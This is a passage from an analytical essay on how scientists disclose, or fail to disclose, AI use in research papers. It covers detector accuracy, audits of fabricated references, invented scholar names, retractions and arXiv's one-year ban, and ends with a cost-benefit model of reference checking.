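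Closer studies of a few journals have found higher rates of published disclosure than He and Bu's 0.1%. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (Ans, Maggio and colleagues, 2026) found statements in 51 of 2,046 articles (2.5%) from the first half of 2025, including four in which authors said they had not used AI. *Lexical Diffusion* (Inooka, Yuki and Nishiguchi, 2026) found them in 4.4% of 633 articles in one ophthalmology journal, with the rate rising from 2.3% in 2024 to 7.6% in the first months of 2026. He and Bu's figure is therefore a poor guide to current practice, although disclosure is still rare.

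### The ratio of 40 to 1

He and Bu estimate AI content as a share of text but disclosure as a share of papers, so dividing the first by the second doesn't show how many papers with signs of AI use there are for each disclosure. They interpret the resulting ratio of about 40 to 1 for early 2025 as one disclosure for every 40 such papers, and Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) repeated the claim.

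The estimate comes from a method that Liang et al. (2025) used to measure AI use in scientific papers. He and Bu pooled the adjectives from a group of abstracts and asked what mixture of human and AI writing would best reproduce their frequencies:

observed text = (1 − α) × human text + α × AI text

α is the share of AI-like text in the whole pool. He and Bu acknowledge that it applies only to groups, so it does not identify any individual paper as AI-assisted. A disclosure rate of 0.43% and a ratio of 40 imply that α was about 17%.

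If a proportion *p* of authors used AI, and it wrote an average share *s* of the text in their abstracts, then α is roughly *p* × *s*. An α of 17% could mean that AI wrote 17% of abstracts entirely, or half of the text in 34% of them. There would be 40 AI-assisted papers for each disclosure in the first case and 80 in the second. If the estimate of α is accurate, 40 is therefore the minimum.

The number of authors who broke a rule could still be smaller, because some published in journals with no disclosure rule, some used AI only to polish their language under a policy that exempts polishing, and some disclosed in a cover letter or submission form that He and Bu could not search. Disclosure is far less common than AI use, but the ratio cannot measure how often authors break the rules.

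### Limits of AI-text detectors

Detectors seldom flag scientific text written before ChatGPT. In the AACR study, Evanko and Di Natale tested 18,467 abstracts from before its release, and the tool wrongly flagged 40, or 0.22%. At that rate, about 26 of the 2,749 flags on abstracts submitted in 2024 would be mistakes. The tool is accurate enough for estimating a trend, but an editor would need other evidence to accuse an author, because the editor can't tell which flags are mistakes.

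Detectors may also make more errors on recent writing. Inooka and colleagues found that words associated with AI became more frequent each year even in articles whose authors disclosed no AI help. Some of those authors may have used AI without saying so, and others may have picked up the vocabulary from what they read. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter, is among the writers who report being falsely accused. A prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged a sample she says she wrote entirely herself (NPR, *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, 2026).

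Detectors also miss AI use. Originality.AI, the commercial product Wolfrath and colleagues used, flagged only six of the 15 articles whose authors had disclosed AI help with writing. The other nine may have contained too little AI text to reach the product's 10% threshold. Results vary widely between studies. Wolfrath and colleagues' tool flagged 11.3% of articles in March 2025, whereas Kelly and colleagues cite a study that reported AI text in 89.8% of 196 orthopaedic articles. The fields and methods differ, but it is unlikely that both figures are close to the true rate for medicine as a whole.

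The AACR team could not distinguish between editing, translation and wholly generated text. This is the most serious limit for enforcement because many disclosure policies depend on that distinction. Better software may not solve the problem, since a detector can't settle disagreements about how a text should be classified. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes two ways to classify lightly edited human writing, as AI text or as human text with assistance, and treats the resulting error rates as not comparable.

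### Why authors do not disclose

Stigma may be one reason authors don't declare AI use. He and Bu suggest that they fear stricter scrutiny or damage to their reputation. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, review the evidence, including work by Reif and colleagues, who found that people viewed employees who used AI help as less competent and less motivated than those who relied on human help. The fear seems reasonable, but readers may judge scientific authors differently from employees.

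Evidence from journals is harder to interpret. At the JAMA Network, authors disclosed AI use more often in manuscripts that failed before review, which is consistent with a penalty for disclosure. But AACR editors also rejected manuscripts containing text flagged as AI-generated at a higher rate before review, and that study measured text rather than disclosures. Weaker manuscripts may contain more AI writing. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving reviewers the same manuscript with and without a disclosure statement.

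Unclear rules are another explanation. *Author AI Disclosure*, a reply to a critic from the researchers behind the JAMA Network figures, says that authors may disagree about which uses they should disclose. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025), based on interviews with journal editors, quotes the advice "When in doubt, disclose" but concludes that journals need more explicit rules and should tell authors that disclosure will not count against them.

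Clearer instructions seem to produce better disclosure statements. Ahmetoglu and colleagues had 31 academic authors write a disclosure with and without DAISY, a form with questions about each stage of the research. The statements written with the form were more complete and on average 127 characters longer, and participants felt no less comfortable with them. The study does not show whether a form would persuade someone who had decided not to disclose AI use. A form filled in at the end also cannot fully correct for poor memory. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had worked with AI on writing and ideas often misremembered, a week later, which parts were their own.

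Authors also risk little by not declaring AI use. Most of the oncology journals that Giusti and colleagues reviewed specified no penalty, and a journal that relies on a detector faces all the problems described above. Roy Perlis, who led the JAMA Network study, told MedPage Today that editors "simply have to trust authors to be honest".

Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, judges nondisclosure more harshly than He and Bu, who wrote of authors' "cautious approach" to disclosure. Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* quotes Glynn's reply: "I would describe it as a lie." Glynn compared it to hiding a conflict of interest, and wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing", which has no clear boundary, and to retract papers more promptly when AI use is clearly improper.

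Glynn is right about an author who knowingly answers no to a direct question, and some authors do conceal their AI use. Ans and colleagues cite a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers in which 17% of mid-career respondents said they had used AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it. Another 47% had not done so but would be willing to. The charge is less fair to an author who honestly thinks a grammar check is exempt. Glynn's complaint about ambiguous rules implies that such authors exist, but nobody has measured what share of non-disclosers they are.

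### What disclosure adds to accountability

Authors are accountable for the whole paper whether or not they disclose AI use, so one can reasonably ask what a disclosure statement adds. The *Journal of the Association of Environmental and Resource Economists*, the other permissive journal in He and Bu's sample, holds authors solely responsible for errors that arise from AI and makes disclosure optional. That position is consistent, and it would be enough if accountability meant only deciding whom to blame.

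Perlis argues that disclosing AI use makes authors at least briefly consider that they are responsible for the content. This could prompt some checking, although none of these studies tested whether it does. Ans and colleagues found that authors explicitly accepted responsibility in only 13 of the 51 statements, and in none of those in the methods section. Authors did so in all 28 statements in the ophthalmology journal, but this may be due more to standard wording than to thought about their responsibility.

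A stronger argument for disclosure, made by Resnik and colleagues, is that it gives readers information they need to evaluate and reproduce the work, and gives investigators a record if something goes wrong. That record could also matter to an author who later faces a misconduct charge. Schwartz's statement that Claude did all the calculations, for example, gives a physicist good reason to check the formulas closely. Without it, a critic might assume that Schwartz had derived them and could explain each step from memory.

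Most disclosures are much less useful. Those that Ans and colleagues studied averaged 43 words, and authors typically wrote that a tool had helped to "improve" or "enhance" the manuscript. Only eight articles disclosed more substantial uses, such as data analysis. Ans and colleagues call this pattern "safe" disclosure and suspect that it is more performative than informative. Even a good statement may leave a critic unable to check the work. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, a study of bioRxiv preprints, found that disclosure did not reliably indicate that authors had shared their code or data, even when they named the tool and described its purpose.

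*Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* proposes that authors tell editors about every use of AI, and tell readers about each use in proportion to the risk that it affected the science. Authors who used AI only to help with their English would avoid a public label, while readers would learn about AI-generated analysis or interpretation. This seems to suit accountability better than a uniform statement, though editors would still depend on authors to answer truthfully. *Disclosure is not documentation* recommends a fuller record for the riskier uses, including how humans verified the output.

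## Fabricated references as a measure of whether authors check

Authors can write in a disclosure statement that they verified an AI tool's output, but readers usually have to take this on trust. The reference list is one of the few places where an outsider can test it, because anyone can search for a cited work. If the work doesn't exist, no author properly checked that entry, since a search would have failed to find it. This test doesn't require working out whether a machine wrote the surrounding text, which AI-text detectors struggle to do.

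Fabricated references are hard to spot by eye. In the *Nature* feature *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine one that an AI model produced. It credits a 2022 review of single-session mental health treatments to three psychologists who have published together. The volume and page numbers are plausible, and the DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) begins like others from the same journal, but the article does not exist.

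One fabricated reference doesn't prove that authors used AI. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) points out that they may have copied it from Google Scholar or a reference manager. A single fabrication is also weak evidence about the other entries. A co-author of a dentistry paper told Naddaf and Quill that the team had verified the references ChatGPT suggested, and that one corrupted citation had slipped in during drafting.

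In survey responses from 94 researchers, analysed in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 41.5% said they pasted in reference entries without checking them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7% did not check references thoroughly. Yet 91.5% of the whole group held authors primarily responsible for getting citations right.

### How Zhao and colleagues counted

The largest audit so far, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. It checks for only one kind of fabrication, a title that belongs to no known work.

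1. **Extraction.** They pulled the references out of each paper and isolated the titles.
2. **Matching.** They searched for each title in two large scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references.
3. **Cleaning.** A language model removed entries that were not academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. A second search with better-extracted titles cut it to 1.54%.
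4. **A last search.** They looked up the rest in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or several papers citing the same title.
5. **Subtraction.** They compared the share still unmatched with the share from before language models came into wide use.

The last step is needed because people have always mangled titles and cited obscure journals that databases don't cover. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the excess:

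fabricated share ≈ unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

The method can't identify any particular reference as fabricated, and it assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old rate. These were the estimates for August 2025:

| Archive | Contents | Fabricated share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
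| bioRxiv | Biology preprints | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journal articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives took in 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. This figure is partly a projection, which assumes that the trends up to August continued through the end of the year. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team examined a random tenth of recent papers. Most of the estimated fabrications are therefore in journal articles rather than unreviewed preprints.

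The increase was mostly in papers with a small share of unmatched references, rather than in a few fraudulent papers full of invented sources. On arXiv, the proportion of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the proportion with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 percentage points. This pattern fits authors who accept a batch of AI suggestions, most of them real, without looking up each one. Research fields with more signs of AI writing also had more fabricated references (r = 0.44).

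Solo authors, small teams and less experienced authors had higher rates of fabricated references. On arXiv, last authors on papers with fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. In PubMed Central, they had published 27% fewer. By 2025, these less experienced authors had largely caught up with the comparison group in output. Small teams may have higher rates because fewer people could notice a strange reference, but they may also rely more on AI.

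Screening removed only some of the fabricated references. arXiv's moderators, who don't systematically audit references, let through an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated ones. Zhao and colleagues also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. This figure excludes preprints that journals rejected, perhaps because of their references. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells reference-checking software, told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags about ten times as many suspect citations in submissions as in publications. Publishers may therefore reject many bad manuscripts, while reviewers and copy-editors remove few fabricated references from accepted papers.

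### The *Lancet* audit

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of biomedical papers as a letter in *The Lancet*. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that the audit covered 2,471,758 papers that appeared in PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. Those papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team checked the 97.1 million that had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research.

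CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how Topaz's team identified fabricated references. The team retrieved the record for each reference's identifier and compared it with what the paper said it was citing. If the two didn't match, the team filtered out likely false alarms and searched four databases for the cited title. It counted a work as fabricated if it appeared in none of them, and as a reference error if the work was real but the identifier was wrong.

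The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. As in Zhao and colleagues' data, most affected papers had few fabricated references (91% had one or two), but there were exceptions, such as a 2025 surgical paper in which 18 of 30 checked references were fabricated. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is worrying because doctors and guideline writers rely on reviews to summarise the evidence.

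Topaz's team estimated that 91% of the references its system called fabricated really were, but did not estimate how many it missed. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, complained that the letter gave too little detail about its AI-assisted method. The article also reports that publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers by February.

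### Why the two audits differ

Topaz's team reported its rate per paper and Zhao and colleagues reported theirs per reference, but the two can be converted. In early 2026 Topaz's team found 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, and it checked about 39 references in each paper:

56.9 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 39 ≈ 0.015% of checked references

Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central, 0.27%, is about 18 times higher. Their estimate for August 2025 alone is twice the number that Topaz's team found in more than three years of papers. Timing can't explain the difference, since Topaz's figure is later and the rate was rising.

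The most important difference is probably the identifier. A work that doesn't exist has no PubMed number of its own, so Topaz's team could catch a fabricated reference only if it carried a number belonging to something else. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested that publishers' software often attaches these numbers by matching a fabricated reference to the nearest real paper. Fabricated references with no number were among the 28.5 million that the team left out. (Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, say that a DOI was also enough for inclusion, but that would exclude the same 28.5 million.)

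This exclusion could account for the whole difference. The papers in Topaz's sample had about 51 references each, so at Zhao and colleagues' rate they would average roughly 0.14 fabricated references. Topaz's team didn't check about 12 references per paper. If nearly all the fabricated references were among those, about 1.1% of the unchecked references would be fabricated. That is high but believable, because fabricated references should be much more common among entries without an identifier.

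The definitions also differ. If an AI tool badly rewords the title of a real article, Zhao and colleagues may count the reference as non-existent, whereas Topaz's team would count it as an error if they found the real article.

Two smaller studies suggest that the true rate lies between those two figures. Naddaf and Quill used Grounded AI's software to rank more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious they looked, then checked the top 100 by hand. They confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 of them, or about 1.6% of the full sample. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the year's publications would contain one. Topaz's rate for 2025 was 0.2%. *Nature*'s sample covered all subjects, which may explain part of the gap, but its count is a minimum because nobody checked the lower-ranked papers.

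The other study suggests that Zhao and colleagues' estimates may be too high. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) withdrew an earlier claim that 17% of citations in 50 surveys of language-model research could not be traced. İlter had extracted the references from PDF files, and the software had joined identifiers to the words after them and treated fragments of tables as citations. İlter then reread the same papers from their source files, checked doubtful cases by hand, and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations that the first version had called phantoms.

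Zhao and colleagues' subtraction corrects for this sort of mistake if their software misread old and new papers equally often. Even so, İlter's rate is well below their 0.39% for arXiv, although one would expect heavy AI use in the field İlter examined. Eleven of the 13 fabrications İlter found came from two papers, so a different 50 surveys could easily have given a different rate. Topaz's count is best treated as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' as a rough estimate of the total that could be off by a factor of two or three. The rise in fabricated references is much more certain than their level, because Topaz's and Zhao's teams both found it using different methods.

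### Conference papers

Audits of computer science conferences are smaller, so it is practical to confirm suspect references by hand. Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. The number of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 20 (0.28%) in 2024 to 275 (2.59%) in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found fewer in computing education, but the number at the field's SIGCSE symposium still rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

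*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) compares papers from four supercomputing conferences before and after generative AI. It found no untraceable citations in the 2021 papers, but 38 in 13 of the 353 papers from 2025. All four conferences required authors to acknowledge AI use, but no author acknowledged using it for citations. One paper contained a web link with a ChatGPT tracking tag, although its authors had declared using AI only for grammatical edits.

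Results can differ even for the same conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated references that the company GPTZero found in 53 of 4,841 papers (about 1%) at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference where three to five experts reviewed each paper. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report that roughly one in twenty papers at the same conference had at least two. They also count real titles with largely wrong author lists, and they describe the references they found as "likely" fabrications, whereas people at GPTZero reviewed each one the company found.

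Some invalid references have nothing to do with AI. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in 0.76% to 0.98% of papers at eight conferences each year from 2020 to 2024, and in 1.61% in 2025. Sixteen papers cited a real paper under the same wrong title, possibly because a conference website's "cite" button supplied it. An author who trusted that button was careless, but less so than one who cited a paper that doesn't exist.

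References are easy to check, especially for authors. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of an automated scan at about four cents a paper. But when Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references, the one that caught the most bad references (32 of 33) also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. Someone has to sort these out, and Xu and colleagues needed 16 people for about a month to go through 2,530 flagged citations. An author who has read the cited work only needs to look at it again, which is a good practical reason to make authors responsible for checking. When the chairs of ACL 2026 found non-existent works cited in over 100 papers they had already accepted, they held that authors must manually confirm that every source exists and is relevant.

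### Scholars who do not exist

A search can expose a fabricated reference only if the databases contain no matching record. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that such records are now appearing under the names of invented scholars. When Brzozowski and Chung asked language models to make up experts, the models kept returning the same names. One version of Claude paired "Elena Vasquez" with "Marcus Chen" in 23% of replies, and a Gemini model often returned "Aris Thorne".

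Brzozowski and Chung then searched for these names in academic databases. They found papers under them on ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, and on Semantic Scholar, one of the databases that Zhao and colleagues used to decide what exists. They also searched Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, for two journals that turned out not to exist, and found 1,655 records. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77. The records gave publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but registration timestamps showed that nearly all of them were uploaded in March and April 2026. Because real people also have these names, the researchers looked for anyone with the same name in the stated field and institution, and found nobody in the cases they document.

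Each Zenodo record has a genuine DOI. Maiberg (2026) explains in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* that anyone with a free account can create one. A citation to such a record would pass a basic existence check, and a critic who doubted the paper would have no author to question.

Ordinary fabricated references can become harder to detect in a similar way. Google Scholar creates entries for works it knows only from other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries for publications that don't exist. Their method accepts a title if several papers cite it, so the more often authors copy a fabricated reference, the more likely a future audit is to accept it.

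### What a clean reference list leaves unchecked

The easiest thing to verify about a reference is whether the work exists. Zhao and colleagues think a more common problem is a real work cited for something it doesn't say, which nobody can yet detect reliably at scale. Mohammad Hosseini, one of the researchers who proposed the duties for scientists using AI agents, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are the "bigger and more important problem". To find them, someone has to read the source and compare it with the claim.

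Reference checks also don't directly test a paper's data, code or reasoning. The wrong formula in Schwartz's draft would have passed every audit described here. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post about the NeurIPS papers, asks what one fabricated reference allows readers to conclude about the rest of a paper. A little evidence links fabricated references to carelessness elsewhere. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of fabricated references found in accepted ones. But none of these audits tested whether the results in affected papers were more often wrong.

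The measure may also become less useful as software improves. Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to invent a citation outright, although it still produced wrong authors and invalid DOIs. An author can also run a checking tool and delete whatever it flags without opening any sources. If fabricated references become rare for either reason, their absence will no longer be evidence that authors check their papers.

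## Retractions, corrections and bans

Fabricated references in a published paper tend to stay there until a reader complains. Retraction Watch reports that Jessica Waite, a librarian at an English hospital, wrote to Springer Nature about a paper with what Waite called a "preposterous number" of them, and the publisher said it would investigate. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper in July 2026 after an article in the journal *Bioethics* exposed its fake references, according to Leiter Reports' *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (2026). Readers also post complaints on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers.

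The editor or publisher normally asks the authors for an explanation and then decides what to do. The journal can correct a particular error without withdrawing the paper, or retract the paper to warn readers that they can't rely on it. If the editor has serious doubts but can't yet resolve them, the journal can publish an expression of concern. It can also do nothing, which is by far the most common outcome for papers with fabricated references.

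### COPE's guidance on retraction

COPE, the publication ethics committee, updated its *Retraction guidelines* in September 2025. The guidelines describe retraction as a way to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". A paper qualifies for retraction if its flaws make its findings unreliable, whether the cause was misconduct or an honest mistake. The editor decides with the publisher's support, unless the editor has a conflict of interest.

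According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE recommends retraction for any form of misrepresentation, including undisclosed involvement of AI, and for papers that raise "serious concerns about accountability for the research". If an editor finds one fabricated reference in an otherwise sound clinical trial, the findings are probably still reliable, which favours a correction. If the authors hid their use of AI, the editor could retract the paper for misrepresentation even if every finding is right. The editor would first have to establish that they used it.

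COPE wants editors to publish a retraction notice as soon as they are convinced that a paper is seriously flawed. It does not consider uncooperative authors or unfinished university investigations good reasons to wait. If an inquiry will take several months, the journal should publish an expression of concern in the meantime. Andrew Grey, a University of Auckland researcher who has identified many flawed papers, told Retraction Watch that this guidance is too vague and that a notice should follow the decision within a few weeks. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, said the committee set no time limit because the time needed to reach a decision varies widely.

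### A retraction, a promised correction and a year of waiting

In May 2026 the two editors and the deputy editor of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial there about attacks on academic freedom. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* reports that at least nine of its 31 references were to non-existent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors. One credited John Skrentny, a professor in San Diego, with an article in a journal to which Skrentny had never submitted anything. The editorial also paraphrased a real article by Melanie Baak and colleagues but attributed the passage to a non-existent paper.

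Steve Lambert, one of the editors, declined to comment while the publisher, Taylor & Francis, was investigating, and the other two authors did not reply to Retraction Watch. Taylor & Francis asked all three for details to verify the references. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that the publisher retracted the editorial on 12 November because their answers did not address its concerns. That was about six months after publication and nine weeks after the first news report.

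Taylor & Francis asked the authors to account for their references. Their failure to do so was enough for the publisher to act, without proof that anyone had used AI. Publishers rarely come closer than this to making authors answer for their work.

The second case also involves an editor, Piotr Zmijewski of the Polish journal *Biology of Sport*. PubPeer commenters flagged two of his recent articles. One cited two works that don't exist. The other, on the ages of football players, cited 16 non-existent sources and four real papers with invented details such as titles or page numbers. Zmijewski denied using AI and said he would correct the references. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*, the publisher promised corrections after the site inquired.

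The number of bad references does not clearly justify retracting the editorial but correcting the study of players' ages. A possible defence is that an editorial depends almost entirely on its sources, whereas the study has its own data. But the PubPeer commenter said that the unverifiable references related to "substantial portions of the publication". If so, replacing them may mean rewriting much of the argument.

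The third paper appeared in *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* in November 2025 and criticised PubPeer as open to misuse. PubPeer's users soon found five references that did not appear to exist, including a *Nature* article attributed to a co-founder of Retraction Watch. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* reports that one of the authors, Tsatsakis, answered a request for comment with "Unsubscribe". The publisher flagged the paper, but Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) found that the journal still had not updated it.

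Even successful complaints take a long time. According to PubPeer's statistics, which cover every kind of problem, the median time from the first comment on a paper to its retraction is 10 months. The British Educational Research Association (BERA) retracted 19 articles from its flagship journal in May 2026. Stephen Vainker, a teacher and independent researcher, complains in *BERA's delusional, self-serving retraction statement* that it took nine months to retract a paper with 21 fake references. He had also heard privately that the association was seeking to retract about 40 papers he had reported, according to Times Higher Education's *Retractions ‘must be the start of AI slop clean-up’, says critic*.

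### How many papers journals correct

There seems to be no reliable count of retractions caused by AI. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), on the blog of the publisher MDPI, sorted the retractions of 2025 by recorded reason and noted that breaches linked to generative AI had emerged. Such counts depend on the reasons journals are willing to state. The higher-education editorial, for example, might well be counted under unreliable references rather than AI. Topaz's team, which carried out the *Lancet* audit, wants research-integrity databases to create a separate category for fabricated references.

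The audit provides the best available figure for corrections. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 papers in which the team found fabricated references, according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature*. They had acted on about 45 papers.

The 98.4% figure reflects how seldom anyone had both found a fabricated reference and acted on it, not how often journals ignore complaints. Some of the papers were only weeks old when the audit ended in February 2026, and many publishers may not have known about the problem. The delay matters because other authors keep using the papers. Topaz told ThePrint, in *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), that some fake references from the worst paper already appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. Topaz wants publishers to check references automatically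 before peer review.

### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv, announced an arXiv penalty for authors on X, 404 Media reported. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, points out that the announcement was a thread on X and not a formal page on arXiv's site. According to the trade publication Research Information, Dietterich based the penalty on arXiv's code of conduct, under which each author who signs a paper "takes full responsibility for all its contents", however they were generated.

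The ban applies when a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check an AI model's output. Dietterich gave these examples:

- references to works that do not exist;
- comments the model addressed to the author, such as an offer to make changes to a summary;
- a note that the data in a table are only illustrative and that the author should fill in the real numbers.

arXiv bans authors only after a moderator finds the evidence and a section chair confirms it, and the authors can appeal (The Next Web, 2026). arXiv refuses their submissions for a year. After that, it will post their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them. Every author takes responsibility for the whole paper, so the ban can apply to all of them.

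The rule doesn't depend on AI detectors, but it misses most of the ways an AI-generated paper can be wrong, because a plausible false claim or a well-presented fake dataset leaves no incontrovertible evidence in the text.

Researchers disagree about how severe the second stage is. The physics blog 4gravitons (2026) supports the rule and calls this stage "probation" covering an author's next few papers. But Dietterich's wording gives no end date, and a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day argues that it amounts to a lifetime ban on using arXiv for preprints. Responding to such worries, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, said that critics don't see the papers arXiv rejects, some of which are "really really egregious". His comment gives some reassurance about how arXiv means to use the rule, but it doesn't limit what the rule allows.

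### Co-authors and honest mistakes

Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compares a hallucinated reference to driving three miles an hour over the speed limit. He argues in Grove's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (2026) that errors creep into economics papers as they pass between many co-authors, and that it is unreasonable to expect every author to check every citation or risk a publishing ban.

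David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University who works on research integrity, replies that references are so easy to check that authors who don't bother can't be trusted to examine their data properly. He would retract such papers even when the mistake was unintentional and didn't affect the main conclusions, because readers can no longer trust the article. Dietterich similarly writes that "we can't trust anything in the paper".

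That goes too far for a single fabricated reference, which is weak evidence even about the other entries in the list. A leftover note to fill in real numbers is much stronger evidence, because it suggests that nobody read the table. arXiv's policy would be easier to defend if it questioned the authors about a single bad reference and banned them only if they had no good answer. The right to appeal may have this effect in practice.

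The objection about co-authors is weaker than it looks, because the rule doesn't require every author to check every reference. One careful check protects the whole team, so co-authors only need to make sure that somebody has done it. The rule is still harsh on a student who has no power over a senior colleague, or on a specialist who contributed one measurement and reasonably trusted the person who assembled the paper. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity campaigner at the Free University of Berlin, replies that the rule is aimed mainly at paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) and that legitimate authors can appeal.

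### Can arXiv enforce it?

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can apply the ban consistently. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Richardson notes that thousands of manuscripts a year may qualify for the ban, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. Pursuing only a few cases would save effort but give authors little reason to change.

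Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 3,353 fabricated references on arXiv in August 2025 supports this worry. Even if the estimate is three times too high and each affected paper contains two fabricated references, more than 500 papers a month would qualify. arXiv's workload has also grown since then. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), Boboris reported that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and that they generated nearly 9,000 support tickets.

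On 1 October arXiv began limiting each author to two new papers a month, partly to protect its nearly 300 volunteer moderators. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026) reports that later that month almost 4,000 papers were waiting for release, and that arXiv was testing moderation tools based on language models but was far from putting them into regular use. Submissions still rose to 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

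arXiv does not seem to have published how many people it has banned. 澎湃新闻 writes that it banned a group of authors over hallucinated references in May but gives no number, and this may only be a loose description of the announcement. Without a count of bans and successful appeals, nobody outside arXiv can tell whether the rule is a working penalty or mostly a warning.

### When checking pays

Richardson's point about incentives can be put in numbers. Suppose an author cares only about avoiding punishment. Checking a paper is then worthwhile only if

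cost of checking < *p* × *q* × *L*

where *p* is the chance that the unchecked paper contains a false item, *q* is the chance that someone finds the item and the author suffers a sanction, and *L* is the author's loss if that happens. For simplicity, assume that checking always catches the item.

Suppose *p* is 0.2 and *L* is 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Suppose also that *q* is 0.016, the share of papers in the *Lancet* audit on which publishers had acted. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 0.016 × 500 = 1.6 hours, so this author would spend no more than 1.6 hours checking. The values for *p* and *L* are only illustrative, and *q* is rough. It may be too high, since some publisher actions are mild corrections that do an author little harm, or too low, since publishers may act on more of the papers later.

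| Situation | *p* | *q* | *L* (hours) | Checking worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.2 | 0.016 | 500 | 1.6 hours |
| Penalty twice as large | 0.2 | 0.016 | 1,000 | 3.2 hours |
| One false item in four leads to a sanction | 0.2 | 0.25 | 500 | 25 hours |
| Author who seldom makes such errors | 0.02 | 0.016 | 500 | About 10 minutes |

An average paper in the *Lancet* audit has about 51 references. Looking them all up at two minutes each would take 1.7 hours, slightly longer than is worthwhile under the starting values. A quick automated scan leaves only the flagged entries to look up, so even this selfish author should run one.

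Checking an analysis can take days, and Schwartz needed hours to find one wrong formula. For a faulty calculation, *q* is probably lower too, because a reader can't find the error by searching for a title. The threat of punishment is therefore weakest for the errors that do the most damage to a paper's conclusions.

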